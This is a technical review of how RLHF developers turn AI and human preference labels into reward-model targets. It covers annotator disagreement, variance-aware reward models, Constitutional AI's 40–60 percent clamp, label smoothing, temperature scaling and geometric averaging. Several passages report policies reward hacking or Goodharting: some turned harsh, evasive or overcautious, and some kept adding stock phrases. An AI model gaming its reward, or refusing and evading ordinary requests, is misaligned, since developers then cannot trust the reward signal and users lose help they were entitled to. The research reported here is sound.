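| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
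| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last category is about mistakes, and even in that category annotators may notice the same error and weigh it differently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and readings of the prompt, not from careless labeling. Three of them labeled some of the same examples and agreed only moderately on the causes of the disagreements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

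### Judges and reward models on split pairs

Zhang and colleagues then gave the pairs to an LLM judge, using a standard prompt that allows ties. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

| Annotators' view of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

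On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often on pairs where people disagreed overall, but not when people had strong opposing preferences. The judge could call a tie, and it did so more often when people saw a tie, so it responded to how similar the responses were but didn't treat disagreement as a reason for a tie.

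The judge also consistently favored one side in some cases where annotators disagreed. When they disagreed about whether complying with a request was better than refusing it, the complying response won 68 percent of the time and lost 18 percent. On the painkiller question, a judge like this would probably be biased toward B and pick it nearly every time it ran.

Reward models trained on human labels did no better. In a standard reward model, the only sign of disagreement is a small gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how often a reward model gave a smaller gap to a split pair than to an unsplit pair. Chance is 50 percent. Their Bradley–Terry models, trained on majority votes, scored 46 percent on MultiPref and 48 percent on HelpSteer2. Two larger published reward models scored 49 and 40 percent on MultiPref.

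Training on every individual vote instead of the majority gave 44 and 49 percent. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, it lowered the average probability that the reward model gave its preferred response from 0.79 to 0.67. Using all the votes therefore made the reward models less confident, but they still could not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. Their predictions can match the actual vote shares only if they can make that distinction.

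### Reward models with a spread

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each response a mean score and a variance, so the difference between two responses' scores follows a bell curve. They count a difference of up to 0.5 in either direction as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and above 1.5 as a strong one. The model learns to match the share of annotators who chose each label.

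This lets the reward model distinguish divided opinion from indifference. Suppose the mean difference in the painkiller case is 0.25 in favor of B. Then 27 percent of people strongly prefer B and 19 percent strongly prefer A if the standard deviation is 2. If it is 0.5, fewer than 1 percent have a strong preference either way. A single score can't distinguish these cases because the mean difference is the same in both.

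The new models recognized split pairs better than chance, with 62 percent on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and predicted which response people preferred as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did. A version that predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings reached 65 percent on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. At these rates, removing the pairs flagged as divisive would also remove many ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such pairs or handling them separately during RLHF, but they tested the idea only by finding divisive prompts in a benchmark and did not train an assistant.

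Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that plain preferences can't determine the scale of the learned means and variances, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted probability of each preference the same. Zhang and colleagues' method settles the scale with fixed cutoffs between slight and strong preferences, but most datasets record only which response won. Fang and colleagues instead add two rough labels per response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. They take these labels from another reward model or an LLM judge.

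A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7 percent on RewardBench. Adding the labels raised accuracy to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. Part of the gain may come from the labels' extra information about quality rather than from the variances.

Fang and colleagues also compared two Bradley–Terry models trained on the same human votes, one with soft labels (the share of annotators who preferred each response) and the other with hard labels (the majority's choice). The soft labels produced smaller reward gaps, as the theory predicts. When trained on MultiPref, the hard-label model was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9 against 71.7 percent) but less accurate on a second preference benchmark (57.1 against 59.3 percent), where its mean squared error was also larger (0.295 against 0.236). Across the datasets, hard labels tended to worsen calibration.

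The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy against each reward model, and scored the policies' answers with a stronger reward model. The policy trained on hard labels deteriorated quickly, which they attribute to reward hacking, where a policy learns to exploit errors in its reward. This is direct evidence that hard labels can harm a policy when raters disagree. The experiment used human votes, policies with only 1 billion parameters, and scores from another model instead of people.

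A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't show when opinions form two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose output can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2, it produced outputs with several peaks more often where annotators disagreed more.

### When principles disagree

A labeler's instructions can also conflict. Suppose the labeler in Constitutional AI always picks B on the painkiller question under the three principles that warn against preachy or condescending responses, and always picks A under the other 13. The label then depends on which principle is drawn at random. B gets a target of 0.99 with probability 3/16 and 0.01 otherwise, for an average of 0.19. Running the labeler ten times under the same principle would give the same verdict each time, so the disagreement appears only if the developer redraws the principle.

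In practice, the verdict would also vary between chains under the same principle. If k is the principle and c the chain of thought, the probability of a verdict for B is

P(B | x) = (1/16) × Σ P(c | x, k) × P(B | x, c, k), summed over all principles k and chains c

where x now stands for the conversation and the two responses. Suppose 30 percent of chains favor B under each of the 13 principles and 90 percent do under each of the other three. Averaged over principles, the share of chains that favor B is (13 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.90)/16, or 0.41. The draw of the principle accounts for about 23 percent of the variance in the verdict, and the choice of chain accounts for the rest. A developer who samples many chains under one principle will get an estimate near 0.30 or 0.90, but never near 0.41.

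Running one chain under each of the 16 principles would estimate the 0.41 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a single verdict. Bai and colleagues drew only one principle per pair. They report that mixing principles seemed to make the reward model more robust, but they give no numbers. The reward model might have learned smaller score gaps where the principles conflict. The variety of wordings might also have kept it from learning the quirks of one principle. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

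Bai and colleagues measured how the number of principles affected an earlier stage, in which the assistant revised its own answers. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve the revisions' harmlessness scores, but it made the revisions more varied.

The share of principles that favor B can differ from the share of people who do, which is 0.6 in this example. The share of principles also depends on how the developer writes the list. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in an ad hoc way, and many are quite similar, so one concern can count several times. If they had added three more warnings against condescension, each with 90 percent of chains favoring B, the average would have risen from 0.41 to 0.49 with no change in what people prefer. Drawing principles uniformly gives more weight to concerns that the list repeats, so a developer who uses the share of principles as a target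 has to decide how much weight each concern deserves.

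## The 40–60 percent clamp in Constitutional AI

A labeler that reasons under one randomly drawn principle gives a near-certain verdict even when other principles would favor the rejected response. Before training the reward model on these verdicts, Bai and colleagues replaced every probability above 0.6 with 0.6 and every probability below 0.4 with 0.4.

### Hard, soft and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues chose the 40–60 percent band after trying several kinds of training target. When the labeler answered without a chain of thought, soft labels led to much better results than hard labels of 0 and 1. The group suspects this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated.

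When the labeler used a chain of thought, Constitutional AI could no longer get a usable soft label from one sampled chain. It tried clamping the probabilities instead, first to 20–80 percent and then to 40–60 percent.

| Labeler | Training target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | Hard labels | Much worse than soft labels |
| Without chain of thought | Soft labels | Much better than hard labels |
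| With chain of thought | Unclamped, nearly 0 or 1 | Assistants learned to give more extreme responses |
| With chain of thought | Clamped to 20–80 percent | Slightly better than unclamped |
| With chain of thought | Clamped to 40–60 percent | Better still, and the choice for the main runs |

Bai and colleagues describe the behavior under the 40–60 clamp as better and more robust. They give no figures for any of these comparisons, which they list among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to produce more diverse and higher-quality responses. They also don't define "extreme", which could mean harsher wording, more frequent refusals or both.

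The 40–60 band did better than the wider one, so the best band could be narrower still. But a band of zero width would set every target to 0.5, and the reward model would learn nothing about harm. Testing 45–55 and 30–70 would be a useful follow-up.

### What the clamp does to a label

For a label t, the clamped target is

min(0.6, max(0.4, t))

The table shows the result for several labels, along with the score gap that each target calls for, which is its logit.

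| Label for B | Clamped target | Score gap before | Score gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | −4.60 | −0.41 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 0.41 |

The clamp preserves which response the label favors but discards any strength of preference beyond 60 percent. A slight preference for B (0.65) and a near-certain one (0.99) both become a target of 0.60.

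*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from Anthropic, gives a formula for converting a score gap into points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players: multiply the gap by 400 and divide by the natural logarithm of 10. The clamp therefore limits the target gap between two compared responses to about 70 Elo points, while a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 800.

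The clamp applies to each pair, so the reward model's scores can still spread out further. If C should score about 0.41 higher than B, and B about 0.41 higher than A, then C should score about 0.81 higher than A. An assistant can still earn a much higher reward by improving its answers in several steps.

The clamp loses more information when the labeler answers immediately than when it reasons first. A labeler that answers immediately might give 0.65 on one pair and 0.9 on another, and the clamp sets both to 0.6, erasing a real difference. After a chain of thought, nearly every label is close to 0 or 1, so it indicates little more than which response the labeler prefers, and the clamp preserves that.

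The strength of the preference can then reappear in the average over many similar comparisons. Let p be the marginal verdict probability, which here is the share of the labeler's chains that favor B. If every label is saturated, a fraction p of the clamped targets will be 0.6 and the rest will be 0.4. The expected target is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.2p + 0.4

The next table compares the score gaps that a reward model would learn if it treated similar pairs alike. For simplicity, the table treats unclamped labels as exactly 0 or 1.

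| Share of chains favoring B | Expected clamped target | Gap without the clamp | Gap with the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | No finite value | 0.41 |

The clamp keeps the reward gaps in the same order and roughly the same proportions, but makes them five to seven times smaller when the labeler's chains split anywhere up to 90/10. On the painkiller question, where 60 percent of chains favor B, the reward model would learn a gap of 0.08 instead of the correct 0.41. The clamp makes the reward model underconfident about pairs on which the chains disagree. For saturated labels, it has the same effect as label smoothing, which the next section covers.

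### Why the clamp may have helped

Bai and colleagues give only a general reason for the clamp, that labels produced after a chain of thought are very confident and poorly calibrated. A simple calculation suggests that this could explain the order of their results. Lee and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 labeler, when it reasoned first, agreed with human judgments of harmlessness on 69 to 71 percent of pairs. Suppose a labeler matches human choices 70 percent of the time, and the target always gives the labeler's preferred response the same probability. Measured against the human choices, the average cross-entropy loss is 1.39 for a target of 0.99, 0.639 for 0.8 and 0.632 for 0.6. The best constant target would be 0.7, with a loss of 0.611.

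The calculation matches the order that Bai and colleagues report, but not the size of the improvements. Almost all of its gain comes from moving the target from 0.99 to 0.8, a step they found helped only slightly. The result also depends on the labeler's accuracy, since 0.8 becomes a better target than 0.6 once agreement rises above about 71 percent. Bai and colleagues used a different labeler, so poor calibration is a plausible explanation for their results, but others are possible.

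A reward model that overfits by memorizing individual pairs learns whichever label one sampled chain happened to produce. If it memorizes 100 painkiller-like comparisons split 60/40, unclamped labels leave an average gap of 0.92 instead of 0.41. With clamped labels the average is 0.08, the same as if the reward model had averaged over the pairs. The clamp removes the extra distortion from memorization because the logit is almost a straight line between 0.4 and 0.6. When the model memorizes a wrong label, the clamp also reduces the error in the gap from 5.0 to 0.81.

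Some of the labeler's verdicts depended on the sampled chain of thought. But Bai and colleagues do not report testing whether their reward model memorized pairs, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

If a bias leads 98 percent of reasoning chains to favor B, the expected clamped target is 0.596 and the reward gap is 0.39. That is close to the correct gap of 0.41 for the painkiller question, whereas the unclamped labels give 3.49. The match is a coincidence, because the clamp would also give 0.39 if 90 percent of people preferred B, when the correct gap is 2.20. It would give 0.39 even if only 30 percent preferred B, and the reward model would still learn to favor the less popular response. The clamp shrinks the effect of a bias without correcting its direction, and it shrinks well-founded preferences just as much.

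Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. If that holds for labelers that reason, consistent bias would be a larger problem than noise. The results from Bai and colleagues can't test this, because they didn't compare the labels with how people split on the same comparisons.

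The clamp may help by keeping reward scores on a smaller scale. Larger score gaps push the policy further from its starting point for a given KL penalty. Bai and colleagues used the reinforcement learning settings from their earlier work for all their runs, so they apparently didn't strengthen the penalty to offset the larger gaps from unclamped labels. We would expect a policy that is pushed too hard to give more extreme responses. They also note, citing the same earlier work, that reward model scores become less calibrated at higher values, which is another reason to avoid large scores. But they don't attribute the clamp's benefit to the reward scale. They could have tested this explanation by training on unclamped labels with a stronger penalty and checking whether the responses were still extreme.

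The clamp applied only to the AI labels for harmlessness, so each one initially had less weight in training than a human label for helpfulness. When two responses have equal scores, the size of the loss's slope with respect to the score gap is the difference between 0.5 and the target. This is 0.5 for a human label of 1 and 0.1 for an AI label clamped to 0.6. Weighting the number of comparisons of each kind by these values gives the AI labels' share of the total initial slope.

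| Treatment of AI labels | Pull per AI label | AI share of total initial pull |
|---|---|---|
| Unclamped, 0.99 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Clamped to 20–80 percent | 0.30 | 45% |
| Clamped to 40–60 percent | 0.10 | 21% |

The clamp thus cut the initial influence of the harmlessness labels by more than half, which could have made the assistant less extreme simply by making helpfulness count for more. The figures describe only the start of training. Later, a clamped label widens the gap between the two responses' reward scores only until it reaches 0.41, and counteracts any further increase, while a hard human label keeps widening the gap.

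This explanation is also a conjecture. If it fully accounted for the clamp's benefit, a developer could get the same benefit from unclamped labels by using fewer AI comparisons or giving each one a smaller weight in the loss. Bai and colleagues don't report trying either.

### What the final models can show

In the main runs, the assistant whose labeler reasoned step by step seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one whose labeler didn't. This result comes from human raters, who compared answers from 24 snapshots of various models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

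This comparison can't isolate the effect of the clamp, because the labeler, the prompt and the use of reasoning also changed. At most, it shows that an assistant trained on clamped labels can be about as good as one trained on soft labels. Reasoning had made larger labelers more accurate, yet the assistant gained little from it. The clamp may have discarded part of the benefit, since it gives a clear violation the same target as a marginal one.

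Bai and colleagues also describe a separate problem: assistants could be over-trained. Some responded too harshly to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. They call this Goodharting, where a policy exploits a proxy for what its developers want until the proxy stops being a good guide. Rewriting the principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory responses seemed to help. The researchers discuss the clamp shortly afterwards as another way to improve responses, but they don't blame saturated labels for the harshness or the stock phrases.

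Over-training can occur even when the labeler uses no chain of thought, which is a reason to treat it separately from the problem of near-certain labels. In a later Anthropic study, Kundu and colleagues trained a reward model only on AI labels from a pretrained labeler that answered without reasoning first. The assistant trained with this reward model performed best after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning and then became evasive, which they call a clear sign of over-training. They suspect the cause was the lack of helpfulness data.

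### Later pipelines

Kundu and colleagues kept the clamp in one of their reward models, a 175-billion-parameter version of the Constitutional AI reward model. They trained it on 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness and the same number of AI comparisons for harmlessness. They used the original principles and chain-of-thought prompt for the labeler, and clamped its probabilities to 40–60 percent to make the comparison with the earlier work more direct. They cited that work's finding that the clamp led to better and more robust behavior, but didn't retest it.

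In the same study, Kundu and colleagues did nearly the opposite with another reward model. Its AI labels came from a labeler that answered immediately, using principles about what is good for humanity. The researchers converted these labels to 0 or 1 to match the binary human helpfulness labels. Each AI label therefore had the same initial pull on the reward model as a human label, five times that of a label clamped to 0.6.

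The assistant trained on these hard labels was about as helpful as the one trained on clamped labels, and human raters found it nearly as harmless. A model that scores conversations for harmfulness rated it less harmful than the clamped one. This is surprising because Bai and colleagues had found hard labels much worse than soft ones for a labeler that answers immediately. The result shows that an assistant trained on hard AI labels can still turn out well when the reward model also learns from plenty of human helpfulness data. It doesn't show that the clamp was unnecessary, because the two assistants' labels also differed in their principles, their prompts and the use of reasoning.

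Lee and colleagues at Google used chain-of-thought labels and describe no clamp. For both summaries and helpful dialogue, they labeled the training data with the prompt whose labels best matched people's preferences, and in both cases that prompt included reasoning. Human evaluators preferred the resulting assistants to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71 percent of the time for summaries and 63 percent for helpful dialogue. Assistants trained on human labels scored 73 and 64 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. A labeler that reasons can therefore produce good results without a clamp.

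Lee and colleagues' pipeline differed from Constitutional AI in ways that may have made a clamp less important. Their labeler was not trained with reinforcement learning, though they don't report how close its probabilities were to 0 or 1. They also averaged each label over both orders of the responses. On summaries, their largest labeler favored the same position in both orders for 18 percent of pairs. If its probabilities were near 0 or 1, averaging would have moved the labels for those pairs to about 0.5 and left the others near 0 or 1. Averaging would therefore soften only the labels that depended on response order, whereas the clamp softens every confident label.

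Their results also show why a clamp needs testing on the final assistant: a developer who compared clamps only by the reward model's accuracy could pick the wrong one. A reward model trained on summary labels from a basic prompt without reasoning agreed with people on 77.9 percent of held-out pairs. One trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning agreed on 74.2 percent but produced the better policy.

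Others have dropped both the clamp and the soft label. Lambert observes that developers used to compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" but now more often have a model explain its reasoning and then choose an answer. This produces a hard label unless the developer samples several answers. He adds that few extensions of Constitutional AI have been documented as clear improvements.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse*, repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model than Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two responses without writing out any reasoning. Zhang dropped the 3 percent of pairs on which GPT-4o gave no clear choice, so every remaining pair had a hard label. Zhang then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

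With 5,000 training pairs, the success rate of harmful prompts against the model fell from 71 to 42 percent, and the model's average MT-Bench helpfulness score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model also kept repeating closing pleasantries. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers from the earlier supervised stage, not to the preference labels. Zhang didn't test soft or clamped labels, so the study can't show whether hard labels made the repetition worse.

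In a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang had another model clean up the training text and again used GPT-4o's hard choices. Training was stable, though the report gives only training curves and no test of the final model's behavior. After one pass through 9,844 pairs, the average gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses was 0.377, slightly less than the 0.41 that the 40–60 clamp would set as its target, even though hard labels set no upper limit. About a third of the pairs still had a gap in the wrong direction. After a short enough training run, hard labels can leave a typical gap no larger than the clamp would allow, so the effect of a clamp depends on how long and how fast a developer trains.

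## Label smoothing and other ways to soften the target

The clamp is one of several ways to turn a near-certain label into a milder training target. The best known is label smoothing, which takes a fixed share ε of the probability and gives it to the losing option. A hard label of 1 becomes 1 − ε, and a hard label of 0 becomes ε. For any soft label t, the smoothed target is

t′ = (1 − 2ε)t + ε

Label smoothing maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the range from ε to 1 − ε. Cohere's target of 0.999 for gold-standard comparisons is equivalent to smoothing a hard label with ε = 0.001.

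### Smoothing compared with the clamp

When the labeler reasons step by step, nearly every label is close to 0 or 1. Smoothing with ε = 0.4 moves these labels to about 0.4 or 0.6, as the 40–60 clamp does, and ε = 0.2 moves them to about 0.2 or 0.8, as the 20–80 clamp does, but smoothing and clamping treat moderate labels differently.

| Label for B | 40–60 clamp | Smoothing, ε = 0.4 | 20–80 clamp | Smoothing, ε = 0.2 |
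|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.598 | 0.80 | 0.794 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.80 | 0.799 |

Smoothing shrinks every label toward 0.5 but, unlike the clamp, keeps the labels in order, so 0.65 still produces a smaller score gap than 0.99 (0.12 against 0.40). However, smoothing can shrink a moderate label too much. If 0.65 is the correct label, the gap should be 0.62, and the clamp's gap of 0.41 is much closer to that than smoothing's 0.12.

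Smoothing also gives the same result before or after averaging several labels, because it is linear. If 60 percent of the labeler's reasoning chains end at 0.99 for B and the rest at 0.01, smoothing with ε = 0.4 gives about 0.52 either way. With clamping, the order matters. Clamping each label to between 0.4 and 0.6 and then averaging also gives 0.52, but averaging first gives 0.598, which the clamp leaves unchanged.

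### What smoothing does to the loss

Suppose the hard label says that B is better, and Δ is again B's score minus A's. The smoothed loss is

loss = −(1 − ε) × ln σ(Δ) − ε × ln(1 − σ(Δ))

Because 1 − σ(Δ) equals σ(Δ) × e^(−Δ), the second logarithm is ln σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting this gives

loss = −ln σ(Δ) + ε × Δ

The first term is the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and the second adds ε for each unit of score gap. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) derive this form in *GRAM* and describe the second term as a regularizer, an addition to the loss that discourages overfitting. As the gap widens, the second term grows at a constant rate while the first shrinks more and more slowly, so the gap stops growing at ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.41 for ε = 0.4.

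For a soft label t, the same algebra gives the original loss plus ε × (2t − 1) × Δ. The added term is zero when t = 0.5 and largest when t = 1, so smoothing has the most effect on the most certain labels.

Label smoothing weakens the correction when the reward model ranks a pair the other way from the label. With a gap of −4.60 and a hard label, the slope that pushes the gap back up has a size of 0.99 without smoothing and 0.89 with ε = 0.1. This helps if the label is wrong and slows learning if it is right.

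### Evidence from GRAM

The reward model in *GRAM* is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts whether "A" or "B" is better. To score a single response, it compares that response with a reference response in both orders and averages the two probabilities of winning.

Training has two stages. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, without preference labels, and then learns to predict which response won. Wang, Gan and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection, and applied label smoothing with ε = 0.1 in the second stage. The table gives accuracy for the version built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

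| Reward model | Unified-Feedback test pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage only, no smoothing | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Second stage only, *GRAM*'s smoothing | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| Both stages, no smoothing | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| Both stages, ordinary smoothing | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Both stages, *GRAM*'s smoothing | 70.6% | 83.6% |

*GRAM*'s smoothing gives ε only to the other verdict token, whereas ordinary smoothing presumably spreads it over the whole vocabulary.

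In the table, smoothing adds 2.2 points on the test pairs and 1.5 on RewardBench, less than the first training stage adds, although the researchers call smoothing critical. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained without the first stage, ordinary smoothing raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.0 to 80.7 percent but lowered it on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers from 80.3 to 79.5 percent.

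The effect on a trained assistant was clearer. Wang, Gan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one policy against each reward model, and GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of a fixed baseline. The policy trained against the smoothed version of this 8-billion-parameter model won 8.8 percent of comparisons, compared with 6.8 percent for the unsmoothed version. The policy trained against the full *GRAM* model won 12.6 percent.

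They also varied ε. RewardBench accuracy was highest at ε = 0.1, where the larger model reached 85.1 percent, and accuracy on both tests fell at higher values. They describe accuracy on the Unified-Feedback test pairs inconsistently, as rising up to ε = 0.1 but also as peaking at 71.9 percent near 0.01.

This seems to conflict with Constitutional AI, where a clamp equivalent to ε = 0.4 worked best. But the right amount of smoothing depends on how often the labels are wrong. The best constant target is 0.9 (ε = 0.1) for a labeler that agrees with people on 90 percent of pairs, and 0.7 (ε = 0.3) for one that agrees on 70 percent. The experiments also used different measures. Bai and colleagues judged the behavior of the final assistant, while the other experiment measured accuracy, which depends only on which response scores higher and so can't show whether the score gaps are too wide.

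Smoothing has a poorer record in language models. Wang, Gan and colleagues acknowledge that it has not helped them much, and cite experiments by Ruan and colleagues (2024) in which it made them worse in some cases. This is probably because next-word prediction involves many thousands of options, and smoothing gives probability to words that make no sense. But when two responses are compared, some people often do prefer the one the labeler rejected. On the painkiller question, moving probability to response A brings the target closer to the truth, though smoothing moves the target further from the truth when almost everyone agrees.

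### Temperature scaling

Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration of their RLHF model by dividing the logit by a constant T of 2.5. As a training target, this gives

t′ = σ(logit(t)/T)

Dividing a label's logit by a temperature of T = 2.5 turns 0.999 into 0.94, and the reward model still needs a score gap of 2.76 to match that. Lowering 0.999 to 0.6 requires a T of about 17, because the logit of 0.999 is 6.91 and the logit of 0.6 is 0.41. The same T would turn 0.65 into 0.51 and 0.99 into 0.57.

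Temperature scaling preserves differences that smoothing nearly erases. At T = 17, a label of 0.99999 becomes 0.66, while a label of 0.99 becomes 0.57. This helps only if the later decimal places carry information. Pawitan and Holmes found some evidence that they do when a model answers immediately, as more probable answers were right more often. There is less reason to think so after a chain of thought. In *Cherry-pick Override*, even the 57 verdicts that the paper counts as overrides had a probability of at least 0.99998, so at T = 17 they would all get a target of at least 0.65.

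A developer normally chooses the T that best predicts human choices on held-out pairs. Suppose a labeler always gives its preferred response 0.999 and agrees with people 70 percent of the time. The best T is about 8.2, which turns every label into 0.7. Smoothing with ε = 0.3 does the same.

If the reward model reproduces each target exactly, dividing every logit by T divides every score gap by T, which has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the KL penalty β by T. When all the labels come from one AI labeler, temperature scaling may therefore add little beyond what a stronger penalty would achieve. Temperature scaling matters more in a pipeline like Constitutional AI, where it also reduces the influence of the AI labels relative to the human ones.

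### Why rescaling can't restore lost information

The clamp, label smoothing and temperature scaling all calculate the new target from the old label alone. Suppose the labeler gives 0.999 both to response B on the painkiller question and to a response that refuses to help with a poisoning. The correct targets might be 0.6 and 0.98, but any formula that uses only the label gives both comparisons the same target. If the two kinds of comparison are equally common, the best single target is 0.79, the average of the correct targets. That corresponds to a score gap of 1.32, while the correct gaps are 0.41 and 3.89.

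The two labels might differ slightly, but none of these formulas reverses their order. If the labeler gave 0.9990 on the painkiller question and 0.9985 on the poisoning one, the painkiller question would get a target at least as strong under every formula. If the sampled chain favored A and gave B a label of 0.01, each formula would keep B's target at or below 0.5, even though most people prefer B.

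For fully saturated labels, the three methods differ only in how a developer chooses the number that replaces 1. If the developer has some human judgments for comparison, that number can correct the labeler's average confidence. To tell contested pairs from clear ones, the developer needs more evidence about each pair, such as more chains of thought or human votes.

### Geometric averaging

Some methods change the loss so that a weak preference has less influence on training. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* does this for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model because it scores each response by β times the rise in its log-probability since the start of training. The ordinary DPO loss is −ln σ(Δ), as for a reward model with hard labels. Conservative DPO, a variant, uses the cross-entropy loss for soft labels, so Δ settles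 at the logit of the label.

The paper replaces the winning response's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of the two responses' likelihoods. If p is the label for the winner, the new winner is π(winner)^p × π(loser)^(1−p), and the new loser has the weights reversed. The logarithms then combine to give a factor of p − (1 − p), so the loss becomes

loss = −ln σ((2p − 1) × Δ)

A label of 0.5 has a factor of zero, so it has no effect on training. A label of 0.55 has a factor of 0.1, and a label of 0.99 has a factor of 0.98.

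At a gap of zero, geometric averaging has the same slope as the conservative loss, with a size of 0.05 for a label of 0.55 and 0.49 for a label of 0.99. For a label of 0.55, the conservative loss widens the gap only up to 0.20 and shrinks any larger gap. Geometric averaging keeps widening the gap, though more slowly than for a strong preference, so the label sets how fast the gap grows but not its final size.

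In the experiments, a large PaLM 2 model from Google labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on them. Most original pairs in the summary and helpful-dialogue datasets had labels of 0.5–0.55 or 0.95–1.0, so the researchers built new pairs to get more moderate labels. They also added a dataset of everyday plans. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against the large PaLM 2 model's answers.

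| Training data | Binary loss | Conservative loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, original pairs | 22.9% | 23.1% | 24.4% |
| Summaries, new pairs | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue, original pairs | 84.8% | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| Helpful dialogue, new pairs | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue, original pairs | 66.5% | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Harmless dialogue, new pairs | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
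| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging did best in every row, but its lead over the binary loss was only 1.4 to 1.8 points on the original pairs, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 on the new pairs from the same datasets. The judge was the same large PaLM 2 model that had labeled the training data, so part of the gain may come from matching that model's preferences more closely. On the plans, this judge agreed with people on 81 percent of comparisons. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

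The policy trained with the conservative loss wrote the worst plans, but it had the highest average accuracy when the researchers used the trained policies to predict preferences between new pairs of plans. The binary policy's accuracy dropped from 94.0 percent on pairs like those in training to 61.6 and 66.3 percent on pairs that included plans from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The paper concludes that matching the labels and writing good answers are different goals, because a policy that always writes its most likely answer writes its best one only if the two are the same. In a pipeline with a separate reward model, the reward model is trained to match the labels, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward high scores. The conservative loss's poor results on the plans are therefore weak evidence against soft labels for reward models.

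It is unclear whether the labeler reasoned first. The paper describes reading the probabilities of "(1)" and "(2)" directly, but its prompts for summaries and helpful dialogue ask for a rationale, while the prompt for harmless dialogue doesn't. On the original pairs, the labels for harmless dialogue were more spread out than those for the other two sets. We would expect this if reasoning pushed the labels close to 0 or 1 and averaging over both orders turned verdicts that depended on position into 0.5. However, the new pairs gave more moderate labels, apparently with the same prompts, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

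Geometric averaging needs a graded probability, and a single chain of thought rarely provides one. A label of 0.999 gives a factor of 0.998, which is almost the same as ordinary DPO. Clamping every label to 0.6 would give every pair a factor of 0.2, the same as using a β one-fifth as large.

### Ratings of strength and adaptive margins

A developer can also ask directly how much better one response is. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a dataset from NVIDIA of 40,476 pairs in which three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The researchers trained their reward models with a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength m:

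loss = −m × ln σ(Δ)

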